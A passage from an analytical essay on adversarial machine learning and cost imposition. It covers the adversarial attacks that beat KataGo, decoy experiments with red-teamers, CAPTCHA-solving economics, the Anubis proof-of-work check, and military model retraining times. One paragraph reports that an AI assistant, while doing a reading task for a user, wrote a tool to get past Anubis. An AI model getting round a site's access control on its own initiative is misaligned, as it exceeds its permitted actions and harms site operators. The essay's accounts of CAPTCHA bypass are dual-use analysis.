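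They then trained a new attacker against the patched program. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo by their estimate. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games in which KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo a little, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer.

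Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from the attacker's game records and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

### What retraining bought

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won again, though less often. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the experiments against two later versions of KataGo.

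| KataGo version | Attacker's new training, in GPU-days | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any retraining | 2,223, from scratch | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% |

Each repair worked against the attack it was made for. After the developer added positions from the December attacker to the practice games, that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. But training the May 2023 attacker for only 293 more GPU-days then produced one that won 75% of the time, so the compute needed for an attack did not increase. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker took so much compute because its training schedule was too slow, not because that version of KataGo was harder to beat.

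Another attack does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot take back what it needs because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

### Nine rounds in a row

KataGo's developer had to keep the program strong at ordinary Go, so he used very few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues made robustness the priority and ran nine rounds. In each round, they first trained the defender until its win rate stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new defender, increasing KataGo's search as the attacker improved. The last column gives the largest amount of search that the attacker trained against.

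| Round | Defender's training, in GPU-days | Attacker's training, in GPU-days | KataGo's visits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The attacker's compute doesn't rise steadily, but the third column is misleading without the fourth. In round 1 the attacker needed 238 GPU-days to reach 1,024 visits. In round 9 it used four times as much and reached only 512. In rounds 5 to 8 the researchers stopped at 64 visits or fewer because progress was slow and their computing budget was limited. About 420 of the GPU-days in round 4 were probably wasted on a poor schedule. Overall, attacks came to need several times more compute but remained practical. The last attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits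 and 42% at 65,536.

Two further attackers, which had not played the defenders from earlier rounds, won 81% and 91% of games against the final defender when it used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. Nine rounds had therefore given the defender some protection at the higher visit count. They had also made it weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of games between the two at equal search.

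With enough search, each defender could beat nearly all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one, so play did not cycle as it had in the 2004 spam game. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still contained games from every previous round. The attackers moved on to new versions of the same trick, in which the group inside the ring was larger, smaller or in a different place. KataGo's network had to learn each version separately, whereas a person who can defend against one can defend against them all.

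Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, and report that the last attacker used 26% as much computing as the defender. But most of the defender's computing, 21,681 GPU-days, went into first teaching KataGo to play Go. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Whether the defender is losing depends on whether she can see an attack and retrain. If she can, she needs little computing to recover, but if she has to release a program and leave it unchanged, an attacker with modest computing resources will beat it.

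Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once, whereas KataGo's network builds up from small patches. An attacker retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network and cuts the success rate of the existing ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But it leaves tests against newly trained attackers to future work, and KataGo's own retraining had also seemed effective until someone trained a new attacker against it.

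### From Go to classifiers

KataGo's network is partly a classifier, since it predicts whether a position is winning. The ring attack is close to evasion because it steers the game into positions that the network misclassifies. The attacker has no budget ε, but it can only make legal moves, and it has to reach such a position against an opponent that is playing to win.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The program is far better than any human, the attacker has few possible moves, and in principle playing well and being hard to fool are the same thing. The defender also knows for certain who won each game, whereas a spam filter's owner may never learn that a message was spam. There are no legitimate users to annoy with false alarms. Failure under these conditions is a bad sign for classifiers without these advantages.

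This is not proof, however, because KataGo learned by playing a copy of itself, and spam filters and image classifiers don't learn that way. The copy has the same weaknesses, which Tseng and colleagues think may be why KataGo never learned about rings. Population methods like double oracle might have found the ring attack during training, but neither team tried them.

The attackers in these experiments could also play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of the defender that never changed. Losing used up only computing time, and they risked no ban for playing strangely. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack, but did not test any. So the Go results, like the image results, are good evidence on whether a fixed defence survives a skilled opponent who moves second. They don't show whether an attacker who might be noticed, and who has to pay for each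 attempt, would find the attack worth making.

### Professional intruders and decoys

People behave differently from attack programs because they get tired and suspicious. The Tularosa study tested this with professional red-teamers, who break into clients' networks to find weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines, and had to collect as much useful information as possible.

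For two of the experiment's four groups, the network also had 50 decoys. A decoy answered scans almost exactly as a real machine would, but every attempt to break into it failed. These failures didn't reveal that it was a decoy, because attacks on real machines often fail too. Two of the four groups got a warning that "There may be deception on the network."

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
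| **No decoys** | 35 people | 28 people |
| **50 decoys** | 30 people | 30 people |

Earlier work disagreed about whether deception works better when attackers know about it. One survey had found that it works much better when they don't, while other researchers expected a warned attacker to suspect traps everywhere. The Tularosa results favour the second view. The combination of decoys and a warning changed attackers' behaviour most, compared with the group that had neither. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, which analysed more than 200 gigabytes of the recorded network traffic, also found that decoys work better when attackers know about them, and suggests that the effect lasts.

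The warning seems to have done harm more by causing doubt, and probably not by making people touch more decoys. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), red-teamers who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. In a test from Ferguson-Walter's thesis, quoted in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, decoys produced significantly more alerts in the group that had decoys and no warning.

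This fits Carroll and Grosu's honeypot game, in which decoys still protect the network when the intruder knows about them. But the attackers had only one exercise against a fixed set of decoys, so the study can't show how soon they would learn to recognise them.

The instructions told the red-teamers to avoid compromising future operations, but getting caught had no real consequence. The researchers paid people for taking part and did not tell their employers how they had done. A real intruder who touches a decoy may lose his access to the network. That risk would make him more careful, and might make decoys either more or less useful. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) reports an experiment with a penalty, in which participants try to steal files from a network of 40 machines and lose points for breaking into a decoy or copying files from one. But its instructions begin by explaining what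 a hacker is, so the participants were probably not professionals.

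## CAPTCHAs and bot detection as evidence on raising the attacker's costs

The Go attackers and the hired red-teamers lost nothing when an attempt failed. Someone using a bot to open a thousand email accounts usually has to pay for the answers to a thousand CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. CAPTCHAs are a form of cost imposition, which means making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile without making them impossible. They provide unusually good evidence about cost imposition because commercial services sell the answers at advertised prices.

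### When an attack pays

Samsinger and colleagues' break-even condition for attacks on image classifiers applies here too, and it becomes simpler when failure brings no penalty. An attack that earns V if it succeeds, succeeds with probability s and costs c to attempt pays as long as

V × s > c.

A CAPTCHA raises c, whereas a spam filter lowers s. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found services that solved CAPTCHAs for $1 per thousand. At that price, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each attempt, so it deters only attempts expected to earn less than that.

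Motoyama and colleagues' main example is a spammer who opens webmail accounts. An earlier study estimated that one spam message for pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001, so if each account requires one puzzle costing 0.1 cents, the spammer breaks even after 100 messages. If the provider notices the spam and closes the account after 50 messages, the account earns only 0.05 cents and the spammer gives up. Without the puzzle, 50 messages would still earn a small profit, and without the closure, the spammer would soon recover the price of the puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues therefore recommend using puzzles up to the break-even point and more burdensome checks, such as codes sent by text message, after it.

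They warn that the estimate comes from one study of spam sent by a different route. Webmail spam is more likely to arrive, and delivering it can cost over 100 times as much. If each message were also worth 100 times as much, the revenue from one message would cover the cost of solving the CAPTCHA.

### Distorted letters and the people paid to read them

The first CAPTCHAs required visitors to type distorted letters. In most security contests, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognising them. Motoyama and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website can change how it distorts the letters at any time and the attacker has to read them.

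They tested a program written to read the puzzles of reCAPTCHA, a popular service now owned by Google. It got 30% of the early 2008 puzzles right and 18% of the late 2009 ones, while people got 75–90%. Soon after the program became public, reCAPTCHA changed its images again. If such a program costs $10,000 to write and human labour costs $0.50 per thousand correct answers, the program has to give 20 million correct answers before it is cheaper. At 30% accuracy that takes more than 65 million attempts, and the website can change its puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service called automation "a big waste of time" after trying it.

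Hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheaper than building software to do it. Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight services over about five months, submitting a CAPTCHA every five minutes, and also signed up as workers. All but one of the services got 86–89% of answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Retail prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand answers. Together the services could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

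Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved in 2007 to $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and $0.75 or less in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The cost of getting past a CAPTCHA therefore fell steeply without any advance in computer vision. In 2012, Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* reported that one large service charged customers $0.70 to $1 per thousand.

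A new kind of CAPTCHA could raise the price of answers for a while. In December 2009 one of Microsoft's sites started using a CAPTCHA that asks visitors to pick out the cats among twelve pictures of cats and dogs. Within six weeks one service was selling answers to it for $4 per thousand instead of its usual $2. Its workers got 46.5% of these puzzles right and took 39 seconds on each, compared with 17 for ordinary ones.

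### Image grids

By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Websites turned to puzzles that ask visitors to click every square containing an object such as a traffic light. According to *Robot Visions* (2026), the first deep-learning attack on these puzzles achieved 70.78% accuracy at 19 seconds per challenge. The paper claims that its own attack breaks reCAPTCHA at no cost and without any training on reCAPTCHA's puzzles.

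In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner and colleagues (2024) solved 100% of the puzzles, where earlier work had solved 68–71%. For one of the main puzzle types, they fine-tuned an existing image-recognition network on about 14,000 labelled pictures. They also compared their bot with a person using the same browser set-up. The bot needed slightly fewer challenges on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This does not show that the two are equal, and Google mostly gave the person a type of puzzle that the bot seldom got.

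Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular websites and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

| Type | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
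| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Sliding puzzle | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

They conclude that bots can beat people on all these types of CAPTCHA. The direction is probably right, but the comparison is loose. The bot figures come from other papers that attacked different versions of the puzzles. For reCAPTCHA images, the bot's time falls inside the human range. The human accuracy on distorted text is the rate at which people agreed with one another, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. The 71–85% for the checkbox matches the share of participants to whom Google showed only the checkbox, so it seems to measure how suspicious Google was of them.

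Cheaper software changes the 2010 cost calculation. If an accurate solver can be built for $1,000 by adapting an existing network, then at the 2010 price of $0.50 per thousand correct answers it pays for itself after 2 million, which the whole solving industry of that time produced in about two days.

General-purpose AI agents, which operate a web browser themselves, were much less of a threat in the spring of 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle. People averaged 93.3%, and every agent did far worse. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to run and solved 5%. For that money, an attacker could have paid people to solve well over 50,000 puzzles. Those agents are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

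### Judging the visitor instead of the answer

Many visitors to a site with reCAPTCHA never see a picture puzzle. They tick a box, and Google decides from their behaviour and other signals whether to ask for more. In the experiment by Searles and colleagues, 85% of participants got only the checkbox on the easy setting and 71% on the hard one. Defenders have shifted from testing whether visitors can solve a puzzle to testing whether they resemble ordinary people with ordinary browsers. Plesner and colleagues ran their comparison with cookies and a browsing history, which a bot's owner can also supply.

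*HLL* (2026), a newer test of AI agents, includes a condition modelled on this kind of defence. In that condition, an agent must give the right answer and pass checks on how it completed the task.

A service that sells answers typed by workers abroad doesn't necessarily sell a convincing history or a fresh telephone number, so the attacker has to get those some other way. The best evidence that such checks work comes from Google's use of text-message codes for suspicious sign-ups. Before Google introduced the codes, Gmail accounts sold on the underground market for about $8 per thousand. Motoyama and colleagues heard that afterwards the accounts were hard to find at any price. They call this evidence anecdotal and say they would not be surprised if criminals responded by hijacking smartphones.

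### Charging the computer: email in 2004

Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation and requires no effort from the visitor. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 to stop spam. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle, which takes a lot of calculation, and the recipient accepts the email only with the solution attached. Checking the solution takes almost no calculation. A person who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice the extra work, but a spammer who sends millions would run out of computing time.

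Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and they assumed he wanted another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and might do so again. At that price he would need to send 2,000 emails a day, and each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold him to that number. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, 1/33 of that limit. But an honest sender's old machine might be four times slower than the spammer's new one, so it could send only about 8 times the average.

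A spammer doesn't pay for hijacked computers, so a limit on his sending can't be based on his costs. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million such machines and calculated that cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each one to 250 emails a day, which reduced the margin to 4. They then checked both limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

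| Spammer's computers | Time per puzzle | Emails allowed per day | Honest senders over the daily limit | Honest senders over the limit in some hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own | 43 seconds | 2,000 | 0.62% | 5% |
| Hijacked | 346 seconds | 250 | 1.56% | 13% |

The last column matters because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while an honest user may turn on a computer shortly before writing. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme would work only with a margin of many orders of magnitude. According to CircleID, a site about internet policy, Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked machines made it unusable.

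### Charging the computer again: AI crawlers since 2025

The idea came back in 2025 as a defense against crawlers, programs that download whole websites. Site owners suspect that many crawlers collect data to train AI models. GLAM-E Lab's survey report *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* covers 43 institutions with online collections, of which 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic and 27 blamed AI bots. The lab says that institutions with problems were probably the most likely to reply. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free program that sits in front of a website and gives each new visitor a proof-of-work puzzle. By that July it had nearly 200,000 downloads, according to Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*.

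The visitor's browser has to find a number that, added to a given text, produces a hash starting with four zeros. A hash is a scrambled summary that nobody can predict without calculating it, so the browser guesses until it succeeds. Each of the four digits has 16 possible values, so the search takes about 16⁴ = 65,536 guesses. The browser then gets a token that is valid for a week.

Tavis Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, did the arithmetic for a crawler. He assumed that 11,508 websites used the program, one for each of its stars on GitHub, and measured about 2²¹ guesses a second on a free cloud computer:

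11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds.

Six minutes of free computing would therefore give a crawler a week's access to all the sites. In reply, a forum user called Symbiote considered a crawler that needs 500,000 tokens for a single site. Those tokens would take up to 138 hours of processor time and cost $2–3, or around $30,000 for all the sites. Even by this higher estimate, a token costs about 0.0005 cents, some 200 times less than paying a person to solve a CAPTCHA.

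Raising the difficulty doesn't fix the scheme, because browsers do this work far more slowly than purpose-built programs. Another forum user, semiquaver, found a site that required six zeros. His phone's browser needed about 180 seconds, while a purpose-built program on the same phone could make 200 million guesses a second and finish in under a tenth of a second. That is a 2,000-fold difference on a single phone, whereas Laurie and Clayton had worried about a fourfold difference between machines.

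Yet operators report that Anubis works. The blog Ramblings of a Tampa engineer (2026) reported that over roughly six hours on one site, Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges and visitors solved 1,479 of them, or 0.3%, taking 367 milliseconds on average. Achim Brucker, who runs Anubis on his own servers, wrote in November 2025 that it was lowering the load a lot "at the moment".

A third of a second of computing is too little to have deterred the other 99.7%. More likely, most of them were simple programs that don't run the code on a web page, and so never attempted the puzzle. That fits Iaso's description of the software, in an article for her employer, Tigris Data, as a check that clients claiming to be browsers act like browsers. In that case, the burden on a crawler's owner is the programming time needed to handle Anubis once, and it hardly grows with the number of pages he downloads.

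A one-off cost gives protection only until somebody pays it. In August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had apparently learned to solve the challenges, in a post that moelf shared on Hacker News under the same words. The cost has also come down. In July 2026 an AI assistant that Farid Zakaria had asked to read a Linux mailing list ran into Anubis and wrote a tool to get past it, as Zakaria (2026) recounts in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*

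### What honest visitors pay

Searles and colleagues paid their participants about $7.80 an hour. At that wage, spending 15 seconds on an image puzzle costs an honest visitor about 3.3 cents of time. The attacker gets the same puzzle solved for 0.1 cents, so the defence costs legitimate users over 30 times as much as it costs the attacker. The imbalance is greater for Anubis. Zakaria assumes a two-second wait, which costs a visitor about 0.4 cents at the same wage, while Symbiote puts the crawler's cost at 0.0005 cents.

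In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants abandoned the CAPTCHA task, although they were being paid to finish it. The rate was higher among those who encountered the puzzles while filling in account forms, which is how most people encounter them. Solving took about 0.09 seconds longer for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need 3.6 seconds more than a 30-year-old. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik followed over 3,600 users of a university's account system for 13 months in *Dazed & Confused* (2023), and concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the checkbox and the picture grids.

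Zakaria estimates that people lose about 23 person-years a year to Anubis if they solve a million challenges a day, and 2,300 if they solve 100 million, but nobody knows the true number. He also says that Anubis completely blocks text-only browsers and other software that doesn't run JavaScript. SourceHut, another code-hosting site, had put Anubis on parts of its service by April 2025. It later switched to Go-away, a program that works without JavaScript challenges, according to a Debian mailing list post by Andy (2025).

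### Priced out, or only repriced

The argument that these defences work depends on their stopping abuse that is barely profitable. Most blog comments with a spam link earn almost nothing, and Motoyama and colleagues think a CAPTCHA alone may be enough to protect many small sites. The owner of a CAPTCHA-solving service they interviewed had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of his traffic. This would be expected if only efficient spammers could afford the service, though many businesses depend on a few large customers anyway.

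Others say that the defender only sets a price for attacks, and that this price then falls. Krebs on Security (2012) called CAPTCHAs ineffective for as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Solvers' wages fell more than tenfold in three years, and then software became able to do the work. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes how the libraries of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill went from blocking individual clients to limiting request rates and then to using commercial firewalls, each of which also places some burden on the defender.

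On balance, the evidence favours raising attackers' costs as a supplement to other defences. A puzzle that costs a tenth of a cent to solve matters much only when the provider closes accounts quickly. The case for using proof-of-work to raise costs is much weaker, because the calculated cost is close to zero and the reported successes have another explanation.

The amount of abuse these defences prevent is harder to measure, because the data cover only the attackers who kept going. Researchers can look up the price of an answer and estimate how many the services sell, and each sale shows that a buyer expected to earn at least that price. Spammers who decided an attack wouldn't be profitable don't appear in the sales or the logs. They are also missing from the 468,000 challenges on the Tampa blog. That figure counts requests, and a few persistent programs may have made most of them. Some may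 also have come from people whose browsers don't run JavaScript.

A fall in traffic after a site installs a puzzle is better evidence, but crawler traffic also changes for unrelated reasons, and a crawler that leaves may move to another site without a puzzle. An operator could measure the puzzle's effect more accurately by switching it on and off at random hours and comparing the amount of abuse. This comparison would still miss attackers who had already abandoned the site permanently.

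## Retraining speed against adaptation speed in military systems

Website operators can change their CAPTCHAs at any time, while the US Navy, according to its partners, used to need up to six months to give its underwater drones a new model for recognising mines. The effect of such a delay depends on how fast the opponent adapts.

### A simple tempo model

Suppose the opponent needs a days to defeat a newly fielded model, and the defender then needs d days to field a repair. The model works for a days, fails for d days, and the cycle starts again. It therefore fails for

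d / (a + d)

of the time. If the opponent needs 14 days, a one-week repair means failure 7/21 of the time, or one third, and a six-week repair means 42/56, or three quarters. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so if both sides become twice as fast, nothing changes. The model fails more than half the time whenever d is larger than a.

An adversary's adaptation rarely makes a classifier fail completely, and the classifier's accuracy may be low to begin with. In tests, Project Maven, a US programme that uses machine vision to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. If a disguise cut Maven's rate to 20%, its average over the whole cycle would be about 47% if the repair took one week and 30% if it took six.

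The formula leaves out several things that can matter more than the delay, including the return of old disguises. If each repaired model no longer recognizes the previous disguise, the opponent can bring that disguise back in a day, and with a six-week repair the model then fails 98% of the time. A defender who has kept her old models might also be able to respond in a day, which would cut the failure rate to 50%.

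Repairs may also last and make later attacks harder to find, as they did over the nine rounds of the Go experiments. If every repair doubled the opponent's next adaptation time, from 14 days to 28 and then 56, a system that took six weeks to repair would fail 56% of the time over three rounds, instead of the 75% expected if adaptation always took 14 days.

Comparing retraining speed with adaptation speed omits the most dangerous case, an opponent who finds a working disguise and saves it. The model seems fine until he uses the disguise, so the time he took to find it no longer matters. In a ten-day offensive, any repair that takes longer than ten days comes too late. Modern campaigns can concentrate their strikes at the start. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States used Maven's software to help strike more than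 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. If a disguise had worked that day, even a one-day repair would have come too late for those strikes.

The formula also assumes that the defender acts only after a failure. If she released a changed model every week, and each release undid the opponent's work, an opponent who needed 14 days to adapt would never catch up. But update frequency, the subject of Zrnic and colleagues' theorem, differs from repair time. A team can release a model every week and still take six weeks to turn a newly seen disguise into training data, so that each new model is trained only on disguises seen at least six weeks earlier.

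### Project AMMO

The best-documented repair times come from Project AMMO, which the Navy began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Underwater drones scan the sea floor with sonar, and a model picks out shapes that may be mines so that sailors can check them. Five software companies built the tools for monitoring, retraining and redeploying the models.

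Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying a model used to take six months and now took less than a week. Part of the time saved comes from how the Navy delivers new models. It now sends them to the drones remotely when they surface, instead of having to take the drones out of the sea.

The contractors' figures differ from his and from one another. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days and retraining time from twelve months to six days. A summary of the case study on another website credits the company with two weeks for each. Latent AI, another of the five companies, claims an 18-fold cut in update time, which would bring six months down to about ten days.

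The last column applies the tempo formula to an opponent who adapts in 14 days.

| Claim | Repair time | Share of time the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment before the project | about 182 days | 93% |
| DIU's officer, deployment | under 7 days | under 33% |
| Domino Data Lab, deployment only | 6 days | 30% |
| Domino Data Lab, retraining and then deployment | 12 days | 46% |
| Latent AI, if the starting point was six months | about 10 days | 42% |
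| Domino Data Lab, the other version, deployment only | 14 days | 50% |

In every version, a very long delay became a short one, but the versions differ too much to show whether this hypothetical opponent would be ahead for a third of the time or half of it. If the "other version" also runs its two stages one after the other, the opponent's share of time ahead rises to two thirds.

All these figures come from the office that ran the project or from companies it paid. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, describes an exercise in the autumn of 2023 in which the team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. That is a full cycle under realistic conditions, but his account is on Domino's website and he does not say how many days the cycle took. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, repeated the claim that the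 time fell from six months to days, but he attributed the new figure to the company, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

The Navy has at least kept paying. In 2024, DIU capped the five firms' contracts at $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported the next award, and in April 2026 Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. The Navy probably would not have kept paying if it had seen no improvement, but the contract values don't show how many days an update takes.

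Much of this retraining also has nothing to do with an opponent. Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy lead, pointed out that the sea floor in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii. The sea floor doesn't change in response to the model, so the benefit of retraining for it lasts. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This case is partly similar, because the mines would be new to the model but would already be in the water and could not change. The example also assumes that the Navy has sonar images of Iranian mines to train on.

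### Collecting examples and training on them

The repair time d covers everything from noticing a failure to distributing the new model. Here is an invented breakdown of a six-week repair.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the model fails | 5 |
| Collecting examples | 12 |
| Labelling them | 4 |
| Training | 1 |
| Testing | 8 |
| Approval | 10 |
| Distribution | 2 |

Cutting training time from a day to an hour would lower the failure share against the 14-day opponent only from 75% to a little over 74%, so faster computers would barely help this defender.

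Project Maven's first year suggests that military programmes can take months to train and field a classifier. Its first training sets needed more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, according to Allen (2017), and the team hoped to reach a million within weeks. At one minute per image, labelling 150,000 images would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The team first used the system on real drone missions about six months after the first funding, and in that time it also had to build its own computing clusters.

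Once the system was running, updates were quick. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said staff in Africa Command retrained the first algorithm six times in five days, according to a C4ISRNET report apparently from May 2018. The project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said in an article reposted by UAS Vision that six refinements took about eight days. By either account, each update took roughly a day. Both men ran the project, and neither said how much the model improved.

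Floyd said the analysts' screen had a button labelled "train AI". When an analyst saw a mistake, such as a palm tree marked as a person, pressing the button saved the video frames on either side of that moment. The team took the frames out of the theatre, relabelled them and passed them to the developer, who retrained the model and sent it back in "a day or so or even less".

His palm tree is a false alarm, which the analyst can see on the screen. Evasion causes misses, and when the model overlooks a disguised truck, nothing appears on the screen. Somebody has to find the truck another way before anyone can press the button. The one-day loop is therefore good evidence of how fast the team could correct visible mistakes in a new region, but weaker evidence of how fast it could respond to a disguise.

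An opponent also controls how quickly the defender gets examples. Suppose she needs 200 pictures of a new disguise and one more day to train and deploy. If the opponent sends out 20 disguised vehicles a day and she eventually gets a picture of each one, she needs 11 days to repair her model, and it fails 44% of the time. At five vehicles a day, she needs 41 days and the model fails 75% of the time. He still gets more vehicles past her by using the disguise heavily, an average of about 8.8 a day compared with 3.7. Using it sparingly makes sense only if he cares about a few particular vehicles or wants to save the disguise for later.

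While waiting for a retrained model, the defender can lower the current model's confidence threshold, which requires no training. Floyd described a slider that lets one operator see only detections with at least 80% confidence and another see everything above 20%. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, which take up an analyst's time. In a weapon, the legal duty to verify targets limits how far the operator can lower the threshold.

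### Testing and approval

Pierson (2026) argues in *Sensing the Threat* that the main delays in retraining arise outside the laboratory. She was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. She writes that security classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt. Useful images are scattered across secrecy levels and organisations, and moving them takes time. Approval processes then "freeze models in time", because the purchasing system treats a model as finished software.

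Pierson finds the problem worst in targeting, where a model has to tell a T-72 from a T-90 rather than just recognise a tank. This takes detailed labels, which go out of date as the enemy modifies his equipment or changes his camouflage. Someone also has to check each model across different sensors and conditions. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption, and her account is an experienced insider's judgement of where the delays are. She doesn't say how long they last.

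In 2024, NGA began a pilot programme to set a standard for judging whether vision models are reliable enough for national security use, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported in 2025 that the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's. By 2026 it was inviting companies into a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. If every retrained version had to go through that process, a six-day retraining would take 96 days in total, and the model would fail 87% of the time against the 14-day opponent. If accreditation also covers later versions, the 90-day delay happens only once. Covering later versions would therefore matter far more than any gain in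 training speed.

Since January 2026, American policy has been to cut such delays. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, ordered its branches to deliver catalogues of their data at all classification levels within 30 days. Its AI strategy calls cycle time one of the "decisive variables" and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that obstacles in testing and evaluation now count as "operational risks".

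These orders and intentions don't show that updates have become faster. The board meets monthly, so a request submitted at a random time waits about 15 days on average. That delay is acceptable for a single waiver covering a whole programme, but if each update needed its own waiver, the average wait alone would exceed the 14 days that the opponent in the example needs.

Skipping tests can make a repair take longer. Suppose an untested repair takes 6 days and works 40% of the time, while a tested one takes 10 days and works 90% of the time. If the defender has to start again after each failure, the untested route takes 15 days on average and the tested one about 11. Testing saves time when untested repairs often fail. Without accuracy figures for each version, Maven's six quick retrainings don't show whether that is the case.

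### Decoys and disguises

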